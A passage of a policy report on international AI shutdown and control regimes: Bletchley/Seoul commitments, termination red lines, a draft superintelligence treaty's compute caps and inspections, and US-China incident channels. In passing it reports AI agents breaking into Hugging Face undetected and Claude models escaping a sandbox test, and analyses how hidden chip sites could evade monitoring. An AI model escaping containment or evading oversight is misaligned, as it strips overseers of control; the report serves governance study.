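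In May 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Access later improved. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic on Mythos, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief. "Engaged" is too vague to show how long the testers had or how much they could see, but it is still fair to say that this promise changed what companies do.

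At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each would set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, wouldn't develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. More companies joined later, and by March 2025 METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories.

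The Seoul promise comes fairly close to a duty to stop, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed that threshold. Even simple promises caused disputes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments because it had not published safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model. Google disagreed, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

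OpenAI had a published safety framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it failed to notice them for days. A company can commit to assessing risks under such a framework and still have monitoring too weak to detect an escape. The Bletchley and Seoul agreements seem to have affected what companies publish and whom they invite to test more than whether they can stop their own agents in time. A compact that relied on the same kind of promise would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses.

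In February 2024 the British government said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced AI, Computer Weekly reported. Nearly three years later, Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all the leading developers, but it would need consensus. Britain has a smaller market than the EU and no leading developer that rivals the American ones, so its influence rests mostly on its expertise and the presidency's control of the agenda.

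President Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", though Burnham notes that Trump has also acknowledged some risks. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. According to ABC News, his government spends about $10 million a year on its counterpart to UK AISI, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

Trump's administration has nevertheless persuaded six American companies to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. The administration might accept a compact that asked each country to arrange checks on its own companies, because the six have already agreed to much of this. It seems far less likely to accept a duty to let foreign experts examine American models, or to shut one down at another government's request. The G20's innovation ministers stressed national sovereignty in their September 2026 statement,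 which suggests that other members would resist such duties too.

The fourth guardrail, a promise to keep AI out of the hands of bad actors, may be the most awkward for Beijing. The business committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models. If taken seriously, the promise could restrict how these companies distribute their best models, while American companies that host theirs would have to change much less. China might therefore prefer wording about misuse that still allowed developers to publish weights. It did sign the Bletchley declaration, which shows that it is willing to endorse general language about control.

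Britain could make the compact more concrete, without waiting for either government, by offering to stop any dangerous agent running on British machines at the request of another member that made the same promise. Ministers would need a new law to do this reliably. The cyber security bill allows directions only when there is a risk to national security, which presumably means Britain's own, so an attack on French hospitals might not qualify.

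## Treaty proposals from researchers and campaigners

Burnham's first guardrail is that people can step in when AI goes wrong. Campaigners want a stricter rule that would ban developing any system people can't stop once they lose control of it. Some researchers have gone further and drafted a treaty that would halt the training of more capable models, but none of these proposals has legal force.

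### The termination principle

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, which a coalition of civil-society groups published in October 2018, include a "termination obligation". This would require an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice calls the obligation "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system".

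The wording is awkward because the duty begins only once the institution has lost control, when it may be unable to terminate the system. The firm in the Brown University example would have come under the duty only after its agent had escaped. A September 2018 draft on the website of the American privacy group EPIC would have required termination if the institution "will lose control of the system". That condition is harder to judge, but the institution would have had to act before it lost control.

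The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, includes among its examples of possible red lines a ban on developing AI systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them. Its signatories include more than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes.

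Read literally, this red line would rule out open-weight models, yet one signatory, Z.ai, publishes the weights of its GLM models. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. For the same reason, the signatures are weak evidence of support for the termination principle. Some signatories may have signed because of other examples, such as autonomous weapons or child safety.

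The principle allows no exceptions, but a test can only establish an upper limit on how often a model fails. A treaty would need to set an acceptable failure rate and define "immediately".

### The end-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss this deadline, which is less than four weeks away. The Council of Europe's convention isn't in force, and leaders aren't due to sign Britain's Manchester Compact until November 2027. The campaign's own account of its progress lists contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but no agreement.

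The campaign wanted the rules to be operating by the end of 2026, but under its own timetable governments would only have been starting to negotiate a treaty by then. The campaign suggested that governments could endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. By the end of the year, a UN resolution could invite treaty negotiations, or a group of willing countries could launch them.

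The timetable also relied on two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The campaign hoped that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. It wanted the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva, to summarise a set of these red lines in an outcome document. Neither body can make binding rules. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel could explain how to test whether a system can be stopped but couldn't tell governments to require the test. The dialogue is a forum for discussion, and turning its outcome document into a treaty would take a separate negotiation.

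Two of the signatories, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, have continued to campaign. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

For enforcement, the campaign suggests national regulators and an international inspection body modelled on the IAEA. It considers the international network of public AI safety institutes well placed to help. China isn't a member of that network, though, and would presumably want its own experts involved before it accepted a finding against a Chinese company.

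### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers, are a better guide to what experts in rival countries will accept. Participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing agreed on several red lines. Two directly concern shutdown: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, and none should be able to mislead its designers about whether it might cross the other red lines.

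IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, for example through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under this rule, a developer would have to keep working on a model if a test was inconclusive because the model may have detected that it was being tested. If the burden were on the regulator instead, the regulator would have to let that model through. The statement also asks AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

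Scientists from different countries could work out together how to check compliance with a treaty, even though they can't commit their governments to one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests, as work that helped advance arms-control talks. It also cautions that cooperation between rivals carries risks. A joint method for testing whether a model can be shut down seems fairly safe to share, since it would reveal little about how to make a model more capable.

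### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a treaty that would halt AI progress, possibly for decades, until it can safely resume. They define superintelligence as AI with superhuman abilities sufficient to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

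Because nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, the draft limits computing power, chips and research.

| Articles | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| I–III | No country may develop superintelligence. The United States and China form an Executive Council, each with a veto, above a technical body |
| IV | Limits on the computing power used in training |
| V–VI | Countries register larger groups of AI chips and move them to monitored sites. Monitors track new chips from the factory |
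| VII | Continuous checks on what the registered chips are doing |
| VIII–IX | Limits on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| X | Protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites |
| XI–XII | A procedure for disputes, followed if necessary by sanctions, sabotage or military strikes |
| XIII–XIV | Tests of permitted models, and revision of the treaty |
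| XV | Withdrawal after 12 months' notice |

Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them. A run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

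These limits are low. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and OpenAI's site in Abilene could perform that many operations in about 40 minutes. Companies could keep running their existing models but couldn't train new ones at anything like the present scale.

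The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ceiling low partly to leave room for better algorithms, which let developers get more out of each operation.

### Sixteen chips and five years

A limit on training is useful only if someone can detect a breach, so Article V would require every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

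The number 16 is based on how long a secret training run would take. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. If the software keeps the chips 40% busy, 16 of them perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years.

Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a regulator should probably use their more cautious figure. Under either estimate, a violator training a model from scratch on 16 chips would wait a long time for a model already well behind the frontier.

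The rule gives much less protection against changes to existing models. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 chips would reach the limit of 10^23 operations for further training in about ten weeks, or in six months on the slower assumptions. Somebody could download an open-weight model and retrain it this heavily without having to register a chip. The training would be illegal once it passed the limit, but inspectors would have no particular reason to look for it.

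### Halting training and stopping a running model

A halt to training keeps developers from making a more capable model but has no effect on the models they already have. A kill switch stops an existing model, but the developer can still train another.

A training run is easier to stop than a model already in use. Training usually runs on thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks, and no customer depends on the model yet. If the developer has saved its progress, a pause only delays the work. A popular model may be running as thousands of copies, each on a few chips and each doing work for someone.

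Under Article IV of the draft, the technical body could order a pause if monitoring of an approved training run revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. Article VII would let the Executive Council remotely disable chips if it couldn't verify that their owners were complying. A model that ignored a stop instruction on properly monitored chips wouldn't trigger this power.

| Chip-level control | Effect on training | Effect on a running model |
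|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between chips | Make large training runs impractical | Little, because running a model needs much less communication |
| Rerunning a sample of the declared work | Can expose a hidden training run afterwards | Can confirm which model ran, but not that its actions were harmless |
| Remote deactivation | Ends the run, though the developer may restart from a saved copy | Stops everything on those chips, but not copies elsewhere |
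| A licence that the chip must renew | Ends the run when the licence lapses | Stops the model after the same delay |

Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably get around remote controls on current chips. They think secure controls could realistically be developed in two to five years, with more time needed to make new chips or modify old ones. Until then, the draft relies on on-site inspectors, and operators would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors couldn't check.

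The limit of 16 chips leaves another gap. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A group of chips too small to require registration could therefore run a very large model, and the controls in the table might never apply to it. If the agent in the Brown example moved to such a group, the treaty would do little to stop it.

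The drafters focused on training because it is easier to verify. They judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer just by running. That judgment was reasonable at the time but now looks out of date, since AI already leads part of Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues wrote that once models could substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. They also warned that verifying this might become impossible if governments waited too long. Anyone building on the draft today would have to address this problem first.

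### Inspections and their limits

Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them into declared sites. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Under Article VI, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the declared site. This would currently be fairly easy because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

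AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, with the right to question employees and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems right for declared sites, but a government planning to cheat would use an undeclared one.

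Article X provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

The council would decide by consensus and initially have two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes against it. The drafters expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services as well, and the treaty would forbid each from hiding sites from the other's satellites. But a government that discovered a suspicious building in its rival's territory could not inspect it without the rival's permission.

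### Breaches and withdrawal

If one country suspected another of a breach, Article XI would give the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But a finding against the United States or China would again need that country's own vote.

Article XII would allow any member with credible evidence of a serious violation to take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, these are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. A member taking such action would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council would review the attack.

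Scher and colleagues argue that the threat deters cheating and that spelling it out makes misuse less likely. They may be right about small countries, but if China bombed a data centre in Texas, the United States would be very unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. The article would be most dangerous in a dispute between the United States and China, whose cooperation the treaty needs.

A country could withdraw under Article XV with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. It would still be subject to protective actions after leaving. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and the drafters acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the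 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Their notes mention a stronger option that they left out of the text. American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's data centres, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. Of all the ideas in the document, this is the closest to what most people mean by an international kill switch. It would stop models already in use as well as those in training. It would also let one government, or a hacker who gained control of the switch, cut off every hospital and business that relied on those chips. A temporary stop would be less frightening to accept and would give both sides time to correct a mistake.

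### Better algorithms

Limits on computing power become weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. Suppose 16 chips need two years to train a model with today's methods. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than three months, and after four years in about nine days. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

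Article VIII would restrict research into more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, and into better AI chips. The drafters say restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. The technical body could also lower the limits immediately if it saw a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

To enforce the ban, officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only some hundreds are critical.

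But AI agents now do a growing share of this work. OpenAI reports that agents do nearly six days of work for each day a researcher works. At that ratio, a dozen researchers could do the work of about 80 if the agents were as good as people. Inspectors who watched people would then learn much less about how much research was going on. They might still find the chips that the agents were using, but they would have to tell forbidden research apart from ordinary programming.

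### Hidden chips

The drafters' own figures show which hidden sites would be the most worrying. The table uses their assumptions about chip speed.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard the site is to find, according to the drafters | When they expect to have registered such sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
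| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Second year |

The last row doesn't fit Article V, which gives countries 120 days to find every group above the limit. A government could miss the deadline despite an honest effort, and its rival might take this for cheating. A longer deadline for small groups would avoid some of these disputes.

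A site with around 1,000 chips looks like the best choice for someone trying to cheat. It could finish a prohibited run in under two weeks, and the chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, far below either threshold proposed for the American register of large computing sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even at the lower figure, 1% of those chips would be enough for such a site.

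Supporters of the draft treaty reply that officials could check manufacturers' sales records and run sting operations against smugglers, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on satellites or electricity bills. Building and running a data centre also involves many people, from engineers to air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might talk. The draft would legally protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

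This is a fairly good answer for private companies and criminals. But a government could pick loyal staff and pay them well, and it would control the police meant to look for the site. The treaty would probably make a large secret programme very risky but leave some chance of a small one.

### What inspectors would see

Any developer planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would have even stronger reasons than companies to keep foreigners out of their data centres.

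Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine the material under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, but would forbid them from taking away data or storage devices. Sensitive sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. The drafters admit other countries might find this unfair. It would also leave the weakest checks at military sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

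Critics could also object that tracking AI chips and interviewing researchers would give governments dangerous powers over their own citizens. The drafters accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is more convincing the sooner one expects superintelligence. The surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, but the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain.

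Less intrusive checks would leave each side with more doubt about the other. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying he didn't know whether his country would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not. A secure chip that reported only the size of a training run would let inspectors check that size without examining the code or data. But it couldn't test whether a model obeys a stop instruction, because that requires access to the model.

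The drafters concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They describe a hypothetical route to it in stages, which would start with declarations, secure communication lines and exchanges of information between Washington and Beijing. Public opinion may be more favourable than they expected. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though this doesn't mean they would support foreign inspectors in American data centres.

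### Other models for a treaty

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes that countries prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions to keep the ban stable, and only then develop more powerful AI under joint control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has a similar aim but no time limit, and would last until governments judged that the danger had passed. A fixed period is easier for a government to explain to voters and companies, but nobody can know whether safety research will be finished in 20 years.

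*A Narrow Path* also comes closer to a rule on controllability, because it would ban AI systems that can break out of their environment. A strict regulator might then have to prohibit recent Claude models, which broke out fairly often in the Siren sandbox test. A workable ban would need to specify how secure the environment must be before an escape counts against the model.

Two less drastic proposals appeared on the legal website Just Security. In one, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. His support suggests that the idea of binding rules has spread well beyond people who expect human extinction.

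In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They add in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

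A treaty must cover deployment as well as training to give inspectors a reason to ask whether a company can stop the models it already sells. An audit of deployment could include a shutdown drill, a controllability test and a check of the company's incident records. Inspectors could do most of this at the developer's offices, without finding every chip in the country. They would miss open-weight copies and secret projects, but governments could start with the few companies that run the most capable models.

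## China's position and its talks with the United States

A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without China. China's leaders have called for human control of AI since at least 2023, but its binding domestic rules mostly cover services offered to the public, and its guidance on loss of control is voluntary. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither gained any power to stop the other's systems.

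### China's international proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Under this short set of principles, organisations that develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. The initiative also supports testing based on levels of risk. Tracing is useful because an operator who can't reconstruct what an agent did may not realise that it needs to be stopped. But the initiative doesn't define control, set a deadline for stopping a system, or make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

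Much of the text is about access to technology. China opposes "exclusive groups" and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI, a fairly clear reference to American limits on chip exports. It would probably raise the same complaint in any treaty negotiation, and it is unlikely to let foreign inspectors count its chips while the United States restricts which ones it can buy.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, is a little more practical. Its 13 points include risk testing, sharing threat information, and emergency response mechanisms. An incident channel with the United States fits this plan well.

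At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. It was still a proposal when Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. Li's proposal gave the organisation no power to test models or order shutdowns. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not include the organisation among the summit outcomes it lists, which suggests it has played little part in the talks with Washington.

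### What binds Chinese developers

| Text | Most relevant provision | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | AI stays under human control | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Risk testing and emergency response | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed in 2025) | Coordination of national rules | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Circuit breakers for extreme situations | No, it is guidance |
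| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Authorities can suspend a service | Yes, if they serve the public in China |
| Cybersecurity Law and incident-reporting rules | Emergency limits on networks, and fast reports | Yes, as operators of networks in China |

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closest to the idea of a kill switch. China's national cyber emergency team and several research bodies wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The first edition, from 2024, warned that AI might one day copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0 makes preventing a loss of control one of its principles. It recommends circuit breakers and similar controls so that people can intervene quickly in extreme situations and limit the damage.

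The framework also grades risk by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Including intelligence avoids a gap in the EU's stop-button rule, which covers a powerful model only if it has a sensitive use. A developer who ignored the framework would not break any law, but Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into technical standards, and a company that needs their approval for its next product may feel pressure to follow it.

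Under China's interim measures on generative AI, the authorities can order a company to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. A company serving the public must remove illegal content, report it, and restrict or cut off users who break the law. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

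Congress has not given American officials an equivalent power, but China's serves mostly to control what people read. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they would probably not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did.

China's general cyber laws might help with such an agent. In a major security emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a specific region. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would give American developers 15 days. But the Chinese deadlines apply to damage to networks, so if an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the break-in, but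 the agent's developer might not have to.

### Open weights and human control

None of these texts bans developers from publishing a model's weights. The framework warns that criminals can adapt open models and that a flaw in one can spread to products built on it. The action plan nevertheless encourages cross-border open-source communities, with safety guidelines for their members.

China's main principle, "human control", doesn't specify who should have that control. A hospital in Chengdu that runs Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 on its own machines can install a circuit breaker, but Z.ai can't stop copies that others run. Open weights are compatible with the principle if it means control by whoever runs the copy, but not if it means control by the developer or a government. Chinese officials haven't had to choose between these readings, because the principle creates no duty.

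The United States may press China to address attackers' use of Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the attackers are running downloaded copies outside China, the Chinese government could do little to stop them, even if it cooperated.

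### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. Neither can check whether the other keeps it, but it does specify which decision humans must make.

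Under President Trump, talks on AI moved into trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called a September 2026 meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials meeting in New York also discussed early warnings of AI threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, where he and Trump approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

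The table compares the accounts that the Chinese ministry and the White House each published. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text. The last row compares what each side reported after the Shenzhen meeting in November.

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
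| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control | Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI | AI "always remains under human control" |

The first three differences are minor. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's own text never uses the term. Since the Trump administration applies it to all AI, the channel should cover the same incidents under either name. Confirming this in writing would be worthwhile, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond any human, and an official who didn't want to send a warning could use that narrower meaning to justify withholding it.

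The difference over military AI is more serious. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this a major achievement of the trip. But his descriptions of its scope varied from "any military decisions" to only "major military actions". A drone that picked its own targets in a small raid would violate the first version but might comply with the second.

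Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, which is almost identical to the 2023 initiative's position. Governments leave things out of these accounts for many reasons, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. However, the only source so far for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's description, whereas both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing after Lima.

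Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding is broader than the nuclear statement but weaker. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in a minute is "involved" but has little control. Neither commitment requires that people be able to recall a weapon after launch. In the same month, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

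It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no separate expert session, so the governments may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the November round.

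### What an incident channel can do

If an AI agent on rented servers in Guangzhou started breaking into American hospitals, the US government could use the channel to warn Beijing. Even if China did nothing about the servers, the warning would give Chinese hospitals time to protect themselves.

The channel could also help each side tell a rogue AI agent from a state attack. If American officials saw an attack coming from China, they might reasonably suspect the Chinese state. Chinese officials could reply that the servers belong to a private customer, name the model and explain how it was behaving. Keeping either government from mistaking a rogue agent's actions for an act of war is probably the channel's most valuable use. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same reply, so the Americans would want evidence, such as server logs, to compare with their own.

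Finally, Washington could ask Beijing for a shutdown. It would need to send the servers' addresses, the attack times and perhaps a sample of the agent's traffic, and someone in Beijing would have to pass these to the right data centre quickly. China's government has fairly broad powers over domestic networks, so it could probably act within hours if it wanted to. A Chinese request to the United States might be harder to grant because of the legal obstacles that Colgan and colleagues found there.

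Nothing published so far obliges either country to send a warning, answer one or stop anything. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi went further on cybersecurity. They agreed that each country should respond promptly to requests for help with malicious activity coming from its territory, and they set up a hotline for cases where the response went badly. Negotiators could copy that wording for AI, but it wouldn't guarantee much. American officials later accused China of breaking the same agreement's ban on stealing commercial secrets. Either side could also leave a hotline call unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

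Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to disclose. Nobody has said publicly who would staff it either, according to EconoTimes. Under Bessent's idea, either country could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but a government can only warn about incidents it knows of. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might well have known before Washington did. The channel therefore also needs to carry questions from the victim's government to the developer's.

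The channel includes only the United States and China. If the agent in Guangzhou moved to a data centre in Brazil, American and Chinese officials would have to ask somebody else to switch it off, even if they agreed about the danger.

### How much to expect from the talks

The talks between China and the United States will probably achieve little. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When Trump approved the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The 2024 Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office.

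Competition also hinders cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Bessent praised the military understanding, but said in the same interview that an American lead was the best defence against Chinese models. New American restrictions on AI chips are already straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Sharing test methods could also become awkward, because the other side would learn something about hacking from a thorough test of a model's hacking ability.

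The more hopeful view is based on how far the talks have moved within a year. After the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* described the new trade bodies as a "management device" that left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". By September the two countries had a separate dialogue on AI, though chips remained in dispute. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could matter as much as the AI dialogue if an incident involved weapons.

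ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who sees the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This seems the best argument for the talks. Officials who have exchanged test methods and know each other will find it easier to judge whether an urgent warning is genuine, even if they disagree about chips or Taiwan.

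The sceptics are probably right that the talks won't produce a binding limit on AI in the next year or two. An alert system is a much smaller request, and both governments would benefit from one even if they distrusted each other completely. They could make it more credible by rehearsing. One side could rent a server in the other's country, run a harmless program on it and send an alert, and both could time how long it took to find the machine and switch it off. Trump and Xi could arrange this in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami.

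## The case for and against one international rule

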